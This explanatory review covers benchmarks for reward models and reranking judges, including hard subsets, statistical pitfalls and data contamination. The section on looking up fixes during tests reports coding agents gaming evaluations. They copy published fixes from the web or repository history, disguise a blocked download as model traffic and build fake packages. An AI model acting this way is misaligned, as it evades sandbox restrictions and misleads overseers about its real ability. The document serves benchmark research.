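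| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4% | 70.7% | 45.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall average, but at the hard level its accuracy was only 28.4 per cent on mathematics and 30.7 per cent on code. On those problems, it usually scored a wrong answer in a more elaborate style higher than the correct one.

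The hard score is misleading on its own because a bias towards short answers raises it. The chat model SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the highest hard score of the 20 best models but scored 12 points lower at the easy level, which suggests that it is biased towards concise answers. At the normal level, where a preference for one style cannot raise the score, 13 of the other 19 models scored higher. A reward model unaffected by style would score about the same at all three levels, so readers also need the normal score and the gap between the easy and hard scores.

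The normal level is probably the closest match to best-of-n reranking, because samples from one generator usually share a style, although they differ in length. Liu, Yao and colleagues similarly note that models tend to write code in one style, and they use the normal score when they relate code results to training.

They also tested reranking directly, using Tulu 2 13B to generate solutions to HumanEval and MATH problems. Reranking with reward models that scored higher on RM-Bench gave larger gains over greedy decoding. This supports the benchmark, but only for a generator that was already weak in 2024.

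The evidence on training is more limited. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the results of training generators, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The reported p-value of 0.07 for the RM-Bench correlation is consistent with a calculation from 12 data points, one for each of four reward models on three kinds of task. Results for the same reward model are not independent, so the uncertainty is larger than the p-value suggests.

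### Ten judges on one generator's candidates

JETTS, the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, combines harder problems with wrong answers that more closely resemble correct ones. It uses only the 1,324 level 5 test problems from MATH, and all ten candidates for a problem come from the same generator. The other mathematics sets are GSM8K and CHAMP, which has 270 competition problems. The code sets are HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, and two others test instruction following.

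The researchers tested ten LLM judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on solutions from eight generators with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. Four of the generators answered every kind of task, two answered only mathematics and two only code. The score is normalised helpfulness, averaged over all datasets and generators. It is 0 for always keeping the greedy solution and 1 for perfect selection.

| Selector | Reranking score |
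|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 0.177 |
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 |
| Best of three outcome reward models | 0.113 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator 70B | 0.095 |
| Skywork-Critic 8B | 0.039 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 |
| OffsetBias 8B | −0.020 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 |
| Themis 8B (unrelated to the Themis code reward models) | −0.149 |
| Random choice | −0.193 |

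The two Skywork-Critic judges are only about 4 points apart on RewardBench, but in JETTS the larger one improved on greedy solutions by more than four times as much, scoring 0.177 against 0.039. If greedy solutions were right 50 per cent of the time and perfect selection would reach 80 per cent, those scores would mean accuracies of 55.3 and 51.2 per cent. A developer who saw only the RewardBench results might reasonably choose the smaller judge to save computing. Skywork-Critic 70B and SFR-Judge 70B also beat the best reward model, but the reward models had only 8 or 27 billion parameters.

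The judges helped less with mathematics and code than these modest averages suggest, because the averages include instruction following, where the judges did best. Most judges slightly improved the mathematics solutions but chose worse programs than greedy decoding produced, and none reliably improved code. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has no special training as a judge, did about as well as greedy decoding, and specialised judges of similar size did worse than Llama on code.

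The larger the judge was relative to the generator, the more it helped with mathematics. When the judge was about a tenth of the generator's size, its average effect on mathematics was negative. On code, relative size made no difference. If lack of capacity were the only obstacle, larger judges would probably do better on code too, so the judges' training may be the problem. Their training data included some code but emphasised instruction following.

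No judge reliably beat a majority vote on the two mathematics sets where Zhou and colleagues could count votes. On GSM8K, only the 70-billion-parameter versions of SFR-Judge and Skywork-Critic did clearly better than the vote, and only with relatively weak generators. On MATH level 5, only SFR-Judge 70B did clearly better, with small and medium-sized generators.

Comparing pairs of solutions also usually worked better than grading them one at a time, because the judges graded too generously. The most lenient gave all ten candidates equally high grades.

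JETTS has two further tasks. In beam search, the generator writes a solution line by line, and the judge repeatedly keeps the five most promising of ten partial solutions. The best judge scored 0.138, compared with 0.195 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a much smaller process reward model. In the other task, the judge writes criticism and the generator revises its answer up to nine times. Revision never beat both greedy decoding and ordinary reranking. The researchers read more than 100 revisions and found that the judges often criticised style and missed real mistakes.

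These judges are from 2024, and selectors have improved since. One example is the small selector that Toshniwal and colleagues trained in 2026, although it also gained less on code than on mathematics.

### Judging problems beyond the training level

Hard subsets also test whether a reward model can accurately score solutions to problems harder than those in its training data. This matters because people can label solutions to easy problems much more cheaply and reliably than solutions to hard ones.

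In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained generators and reward models only on MATH problems of levels 1 to 3, using both step labels and final-answer labels for the reward models. They then sampled up to 1,024 solutions to each MATH-500 problem and compared three ways of choosing among them. The table gives the results for levels 4 and 5 with 1,024 samples.

| Generator | Reward model | Majority vote | Best-of-n | Weighted vote |
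|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7 billion | 19.2% | 19.9% | 24.1% |
| 7 billion | 34 billion | 19.2% | 26.0% | 27.8% |
| 34 billion | 7 billion | 26.4% | 24.4% | 30.7% |
| 34 billion | 34 billion | 26.4% | 27.0% | 32.6% |

The reward models' scores were still somewhat useful on harder problems, since weighting the votes by them helped in every case. Best-of-n was much less reliable. It beat the majority vote by only 0.6 points, or about two problems, when the generator and reward model both had 34 billion parameters, and it did worse than the vote with the small reward model and the large generator. Sun and colleagues suggest over-optimisation as a possible cause.

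They also conclude that the weighted vote has a larger advantage over the majority vote on hard problems. In relative terms this holds for all four combinations of models, but in percentage points it depends on the generator. For the two 34-billion-parameter models, the gain was 6.2 points on hard problems (levels 4 and 5) and 5.9 on easy ones (levels 1 to 3). For the two 7-billion-parameter models, it was 4.9 points on hard problems and 6.4 on easy ones.

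A smaller test on code gave similar results. The researchers trained on APPS's introductory problems and chose among 16 programs for each harder one. With 34-billion-parameter models, greedy decoding fully solved 6.0 per cent of 300 interview problems, and best-of-16 solved 10.7 per cent. On 100 competition problems, the number solved rose from one to three, which is too small an increase to be strong evidence.

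Du and colleagues compared the MATH accuracy of eight Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with their RewardMATH scores and found a correlation of 0.83. This suggests that models that are better at solving problems are also better at recognising correct solutions. With only eight models, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.97.

That study measures judging by the average probability a model assigns to the tokens of a solution's final answer, without asking the model for a verdict on the reasoning. A model that can solve a problem will tend to assign a high probability to the right answer, so the score partly reflects solving ability by design. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that good solvers can find errors in an argument.

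The method worked better than asking the model for a verdict. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it scored 27.1 per cent on RewardMATH. The same model scored 13.3 per cent when it graded solutions in words, and 16.6 per cent when the researchers used the probability that it would answer "yes" if asked whether the solution was correct.

If judging a solution depends on being able to solve the problem, selection will be least reliable on the problems where it could improve accuracy most. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that selection does not fail completely on these problems. But their base models had already learned from large amounts of mathematical text, and only the final stage of training was limited to problems at level 3 or below.

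### Hard sets in 2026

Researchers in 2026 still use the tests described above. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (November 2026) uses RewardBench and RM-Bench to test reward models that write out an evaluation. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) uses RM-Bench to test a way of removing biases from reward models.

*MedPRMBench* (April 2026) tests whether reward models can find faulty steps in medical reasoning, and it classes 700 of its 6,500 test samples as especially hard. In these samples, each faulty step contains only one type of error, the error has a low severity score and leaves the final answer unchanged, and GPT-4o-mini failed the original question in all eight attempts.

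Eight of nine leading models scored lower on the subset than on the full test, but the average fall was 1.5 points. A simple accuracy near 50 per cent on 700 samples has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so the fall could be due to chance. That eight models agree is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all tested on the same samples. Selecting questions that a model cannot answer evidently does not make errors in the solutions much harder to find.

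Other recent hard subsets are meant for testing generators. *Multi-Agent System Search via Active Substructure-aware Policy Optimization* (2026) uses only the level 5 problems from MATH and the GSM8K problems with the lowest solve rates, so that problems a single model call can already answer do not dominate the comparison. A single call solves only 48.6 per cent of the selected GSM8K problems, and according to the paper, its scores should not be compared with those on the full sets. Researchers could test reranking on problems like these, which leave much more room for improvement than the full GSM8K set.

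### What hard subsets cost

Keeping only the hard problems leaves a smaller test set, which increases the sampling error. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (October 2026) draws 32 solutions per problem on the small AMC and AIME sets, compared with 8 on MATH-500. This reduces the noise from the generator but not from having so few problems. Merging years helps a little, and *Structure Over Scale* (November 2026) combines the 2025 and 2026 AIME into a set of 60 problems.

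Tests for reward models have the same problem, and some studies make it worse by using part of the test to develop their method. *Beyond Rubrics* (June 2026) sets aside 100 of RewardBench 2's 183 mathematics items for development, which leaves 83 for testing. With 83 items, the standard error at 70 per cent accuracy is about 5 percentage points.

A subset can also be unfair to the model that helped select it. *Structure Over Scale* uses Skywork-Hard, a set of 6,702 problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved less than 19 per cent of the time. Suppose two generators each solve 600 of 1,000 problems, and 500 of the problems they solve are the same. If researchers keep only the 400 problems that the first generator failed, it scores 0 on them. The second solves 100 of them and scores 25 per cent, although the two solved equally many of the original 1,000.

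A subset of pairs that one reward model got wrong is biased against that model, and probably against others trained on the same data. Choosing problems that a generator failed to solve creates a less direct bias, but it may still disadvantage reward models built from that generator, which could have the same weaknesses. Researchers can reduce this risk by using several unrelated models to select the items and then testing different ones.

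Finally, a hard subset tends to contain a larger share of faulty items than the full set. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 problems have a wrong reference answer and that a generator solves 95 per cent of the other 980. If it never matches a wrong reference answer, it fails 49 sound problems and all 20 faulty ones, so 29 per cent of its failures are faulty items. If it improves to 99 per cent of the sound problems, that share rises to 67 per cent. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve and found a similar concentration, with faults in 59.4 per cent of them.

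A problem with a wrong reference answer distorts a comparison between rerankers most when a few candidate solutions happen to match that answer. Preference Proxy Evaluations removes problems for which very few candidates are accepted, which excludes many such cases but also excludes sound problems that the generator rarely solves. Keeping those sound problems requires people to check the reference answers and tests by hand.

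## How does data contamination distort these benchmarks?

A benchmark with correct answers and fair tests can still give misleading scores if a model was trained on its problems, answers or labelled comparisons. In a reranking test, either the generator or the reward model can be contaminated this way, and the effect on the score depends on which one it is.

### How each leak changes the score

Suppose each attempt by a generator has a 30 per cent chance of solving any problem in a test. The system draws eight candidates, and the reward model closes half of the headroom. The table compares this clean test with two contaminated versions. A generator that has memorised a problem always solves it, and a reward model that has memorised an answer picks a correct candidate whenever the pool has one.

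| Test | Pass@1 | Best-of-8 | Pass@8 | Headroom | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 30% | 62% | 94% | 64 points | 50% |
| Generator memorised half of the problems | 65% | 81% | 97% | 32 points | 50% |
| Reward model memorised half of the answers | 30% | 78% | 94% | 64 points | 75% |

The leak of benchmark problems to the generator raises best-of-8 accuracy by 19 points, although the reward model is no better. It also halves the headroom, so reranking adds 16 points instead of 32 and looks less useful than it is. The share of headroom closed doesn't change, because the generator's samples for the memorised problems are all correct and the reward model's choice among them doesn't affect the score.

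Weak memorization can have the opposite effect on very hard problems. If it raises the generator's chance of solving a problem from 1 to 17 per cent per attempt, the headroom with 16 candidates grows from 0.14 to 0.78. Some correct candidates may then combine a memorized answer with poor reasoning, and a reward model that checks steps would give them lower scores.

Contamination of the reward model's training data is harder to notice than contamination of the generator's, because pass@1 and pass@8 stay the same. The reward model picks correct solutions more often, which looks like better judgement even though it has only recognised answers. In a comparison test, its training data may include the labelled pairs. If it has memorised 10 per cent of them and judges 80 per cent of the rest correctly, it scores 82 per cent.

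A third distortion arises when a reward-model benchmark uses problems from the evaluations whose results it is meant to predict. Suppose that differences between reward models' scores come equally from judging skill, memory of the MATH problems, and luck that varies from test to test. If the benchmark and the reranking test both use MATH problems, they share two of the three sources, and their scores correlate at 2/3, or 0.67. If the reranking test uses new problems, they share only skill, and the correlation falls to 1/√(3 × 2), or 0.41.

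Malik and colleagues object that earlier benchmarks reuse existing prompts. Of the eight they compare with RewardBench 2, counting the two parts of PPE separately, only PPE's human-preference part uses unseen prompts. Frick and colleagues built the correctness part from public benchmarks, including MATH, which the best-of-16 experiment also uses. The correctness part's high correlation with that experiment's results therefore comes partly from testing on the same material.

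Giving every reranker the same candidate pools cancels most of the effect of generator contamination, since it raises all their scores by the same amount. But the comparison loses statistical power because fewer problems separate the rerankers. In the earlier example, two rerankers differed on 24 of 500 problems, with one correct on 18 and the other on 6. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 2 per cent of the time. If the generator had memorised half of the problems, the split might be 9 to 3, and the chance figure would rise to about 15 per cent.

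Shared pools of candidate solutions do not correct for a leak into one reward model's training data, because only that model benefits. They also do not fully cancel a leak into the generator's training data if a reward model comes from the same base model as the generator. That reward model may have memorized the same solutions and give them high scores for that reason.

### GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K

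A model that has memorised part of a test should do worse on new problems of the same kind and difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* with GSM1k, a set of 1,205 problems modelled on GSM8K and written by people without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that many steps.

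A second group solved every problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers dropped any problem on which the answers differed, leaving 1,419 of the original 2,108. After a further quality check, they removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K.

A fall in accuracy is evidence of contamination only if the new problems are no harder than those in GSM8K, so the researchers compared the difficulty of the two sets. People shown four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both sets, although these models are weak and presumably solve few problems in either.

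The worst models scored up to 8 per cent lower on GSM1k, the new set, than on GSM8k. With about 1,200 problems in each set, a gap of 2 or 3 points could be chance for any one model, but almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time, including those in the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no loss. Even Phi-2, which lost 6 per cent, solved over half of the new problems, so it had not just memorised answers.

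Memorisation seems to explain only part of the loss in accuracy. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to lose more accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their training data but lost almost no accuracy. Developers can also overfit a benchmark without training on it, for example by collecting similar problems or by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it.

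Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL, one of the models whose accuracy dropped most, assigned the test problems a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a process reward model, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model passed on information about correct reasoning for GSM8K. This is a guess based on one model. If it is right, checking the generator's own training text for benchmark problems would not detect this contamination.

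### Completing truncated MATH-500 problems

Researchers can also test for memorisation directly by giving a model the start of a problem and asking it to continue. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, cut problems off after 40, 60 or 80 per cent of their length and counted how often a model reproduced the rest exactly and how often its continuation contained the right answer to the full problem.

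In one case, when given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question exactly, asking whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly. Llama3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors from the same opening. The table shows how often three models reproduced the missing 40 per cent of a problem.

| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
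|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6 per cent of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4 per cent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2 and 1 per cent. This pattern is hard to explain except by memory of the older problems, because any mathematical skill that might help a model guess how a problem ends should help on the new problems too.

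A model's ability to complete a truncated problem suggests contamination only if the problem is cut off early enough. When the models saw the first 80 per cent of each AIME 2025 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the text of 5 of the 30 problems and Llama completed 3, presumably because some endings are easy to guess.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, while Llama hardly improved or got worse. Wu and colleagues argue that this training makes the model more likely to produce memorised answers. Shao and colleagues, who had reported the effect earlier, proposed instead that it strengthens behaviours the model already has, such as writing code while it reasons.

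To separate the explanations, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps. On these problems, training with correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards ruined its performance. The researchers also measured how much the wording of the model's responses overlapped before and after training with random rewards. The overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on the new problems, where 1 means identical wording.

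This answer to the rival account is only partly convincing. Long arithmetic expressions call for different skills from contest problems, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 might be useless on them. The mechanism Wu and colleagues propose also fits both explanations. Their training method limits how much one update can change a token's probability, here to 20 per cent in either direction. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so random rewards tend to raise that token's probability. That would strengthen anything the model is already likely to write, whether a memorised answer or a habit of writing code. The completion results do not depend on which explanation is right.

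Many of the reranking experiments described earlier use Qwen2.5 generators and MATH problems, so their pass@1 is probably too high. The reward models are a greater worry, because several of them belong to the same family. Wu and colleagues tested only generators, but a reward model built from Qwen2.5-Math may retain some of the answers that model memorised and recognise them instead of checking solutions. Researchers could test this by giving the reward model truncated problems with bare final answers and measuring whether it still scores the correct ones higher.

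MATH also has a documented overlap with reward-model training data. Lightman and colleagues trained on the 4,500 test problems they left out of MATH-500, so a reward model trained on their step labels, PRM800K, may recognise most problems in the full test set. JETTS uses 1,324 level 5 problems from that test set, and about nine in ten of them should be among the 4,500.

### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

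The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public Python projects, and many AI developers train models on those projects' code and release notes. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description does not clearly specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

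For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 had each task's number, description, official fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it could rephrase its questions, change the model's general instructions, or write the first words of the reply for the model to continue. After each turn, another model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. Where the evidence was strong, a further check confirmed that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

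All three models reproduced an official fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks. One Django task concerns a check that wrongly accepts usernames ending in a line break. Given only the task's number, Gemini 3 Flash named the right file and produced the official fix, which replaces the dollar sign at the end of two regular expressions with `\Z`. It also gave the right line numbers, which it could not have worked out through programming skill alone.

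These probes show that the models had seen some of the fixes, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI published examples instead of the share of tasks each model remembered, and a model may have been able to solve a task without remembering its fix. OpenAI found fewer and weaker cases of contamination on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The over-strict tests described earlier distort a reranking comparison more when there is contamination. A reward model that has memorized Django's release notes may favor a patch because it uses the name `edit_only`, and it then gains a point for memorization.

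### Looking up the fix during the test

A coding agent can find a fix while it works, even if it doesn't remember one from training. Scale Labs presented SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 as resistant to contamination, but the tasks came from public projects that had already fixed the faults. Agents could find these fixes on the web and, in some versions of the test environment, in the project's stored history, which included later changes.

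In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain, of the coding-tool company Cursor, measured how often Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved existing fixes. An automated auditor read the records of the model's attempts at all 731 public tasks without knowing which had passed. The agent found the published fix on the web and copied it almost exactly in 57 per cent of attempts, and took the fix from the project's history in 9 per cent. Of the successful attempts, 63 per cent had retrieved the fix.

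Jain then deleted the history and blocked internet access except for downloading software packages. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor has an interest in the result because it prefers its private benchmark, but its own model fell the most.

If 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successes used a retrieved fix, those successes make up about 55 per cent of all tasks. Its score fell by only 14 points, so the agent could apparently have solved roughly three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. A frontier model copied the official solution from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of them with the site blocked. The other 114 are about 16 per cent of the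 benchmark.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also saw agents search both the stored history and the original projects online. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub, but its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that stronger models may find other ways. The AI company Poolside reports in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that its agent had been taking solutions from the history, and that other shortcuts remained after the company removed that one. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because of such copying.

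SWE-bench Verified also lets models find fixes in a repository's history, though earlier models seldom did so. When NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed records of several models, it found only OpenAI's o3 using newer versions of the code to solve a task. Claude Opus 4 sometimes looked at later changes but never at the official fix. By November 2026, *Maco-RL* (2026) had reported a model that retrieved a Django fix from the history with one command. The model had done similar copying during its reinforcement learning, where it earned a reward for it.

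A looked-up fix, like a memorised one, raises pass@1 and leaves less room for reranking to improve it. Perfect selection could add at most 27 points to a pass@1 of 73.0 per cent, but at most 13 to one of 87.1 per cent. A selector that can run commands in the project might also look up the fix and choose the patch that resembles it. To compare such a selector fairly with a reward model that only reads the patches, researchers have to seal the environment during selection as well as generation.

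Sealing the test environment takes more than blocking a few websites. Dan and colleagues let agents connect only to the language model itself, and Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to the model, which the system blocked. Some agents that could not download a package built a fake version but did not include it in the patch they submitted, so their patches passed in their own workspace but failed when the researchers tested them in a clean copy of the project. Sealing the environment also removes legitimate tools, such as online documentation, and losing them may explain part of any fall in scores.

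### Overlap between preference data and RewardBench

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) presents about 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models trained on them. The models took leading places on RewardBench, but some of the training prompts turned out to overlap with the benchmark's. The Skywork developers released a second version of the data without those prompts and tested again, and scores rose in most categories.

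Removing the overlapping prompts did not lower the high scores, which suggests that the overlap was not an important source of them. The overlap may have helped little because the models had seen the prompts with other answers, which is much less useful than seeing the benchmark's labelled pairs. Removing the prompts also changed the mix of training data, which could have improved the models for unrelated reasons.

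RewardBench 2 uses mostly new prompts, so it can serve as a check for contamination. Malik and colleagues report scores of 75.8 per cent for the first version of the larger Skywork model and 75.3 per cent for the second. On mathematics, the first version scored 70.5 per cent and the second 67.2 per cent, a difference of six items out of 183. If the first version's skill had been mostly memory, one would expect it to do worse than the second on new prompts, but it did not.

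The result is reassuring about this overlap, but other overlaps could still do harm. Many developers train on the same public preference data, as Malik and colleagues did with Skywork's. If such data included the benchmark's actual answers, the scores of many models could rise at once, and readers could not tell from a leaderboard.

### Defences and how they fail

The simplest defence is to use problems published after a model's training cutoff, such as recent ones from LiveCodeBench or new mathematics contests. The Qwen models could not complete truncated problems from AIME 2025, which shows that this defence works.

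New problems prevent contamination only until developers train models on them. AIME 2025 was new to Qwen2.5, but it may be in the training data of any model from 2026. In a reranking test, the problems must be newer than the training data of both the generator and the reward model. If a study pairs a 2024 generator with a 2026 reward model on AIME 2025, the generator can't have seen the problems, but the reward model may have. Giving every reward model the same pool of solutions mostly cancels the effect of a contaminated generator, but not that of a contaminated reward model. New contests are also small, and their difficulty varies from year to year, so a lower score on the latest one is weak evidence that a model had memorised the earlier ones.

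A benchmark's publication date is only a rough guide to whether a model saw its problems in training. When given truncated problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than half of those from MATH-500 but only one of 272 from the 2022 MinervaMath set.

Rewriting problems is another option. In the AIME problem from the first section, the bases for which 17_b divides 97_b add up to 70. If the numbers become 18_b and 98_b, b + 8 must divide 64, so the bases are 24 and 56 and their sum is 80. A generator that has memorised the answer 70 would fail. The change would also expose a reward model that recognises answers, because that model would give high scores to candidates ending in 70.

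However, a model that has memorized the method can still solve a problem after its numbers are changed. Zhang and colleagues point out that changing the numbers covers only a tiny part of the possible problems. Writing entirely new problems, as they did for GSM1k, avoids this but takes much more work. They discarded about a third of their problems because of disagreements over the answer, even at grade-school level, and matching the difficulty of olympiad problems would be harder still.

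Benchmark makers can also keep problems private. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k, but to test commercial models they had to send the problems to the companies that run those models. The researchers thought the companies were unlikely to train on the problems, but kept some unused ones in reserve in case that happened. Reward models with public weights avoid this risk, because the benchmark's owner can run them on its own computers.

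Outsiders cannot check a private test set for faults. OpenAI could audit SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks only because it could read them. Keeping problems private is also difficult in reranking research, because teams share pools of candidate solutions so that others can test new reward models on them, and those solutions reveal most of what is in the problems.

Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 mostly from unpublished prompts and made sure that none overlapped with twenty widely used evaluations. This removes the most obvious way for shared problems to inflate the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and results on those evaluations.

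The search does not cover the data that other developers use to train reward models. Text-matching software can also miss a problem that someone has reworded or translated, such as a textbook exercise that a user has put to a chatbot. The benchmark's prompts are now public, so a reward model trained in 2026 may have learned from them.

Replacing the prompts regularly would reduce contamination. Frick and colleagues can collect a new set of human votes for PPE whenever they want, which would largely remove the effect of any leak of the old set. But scores on the new set would not be directly comparable with earlier results unless someone reran the older reward models on it. PPE's mathematics and code problems come from public benchmarks, so new votes would not protect the part of the test that is closest to reranking.
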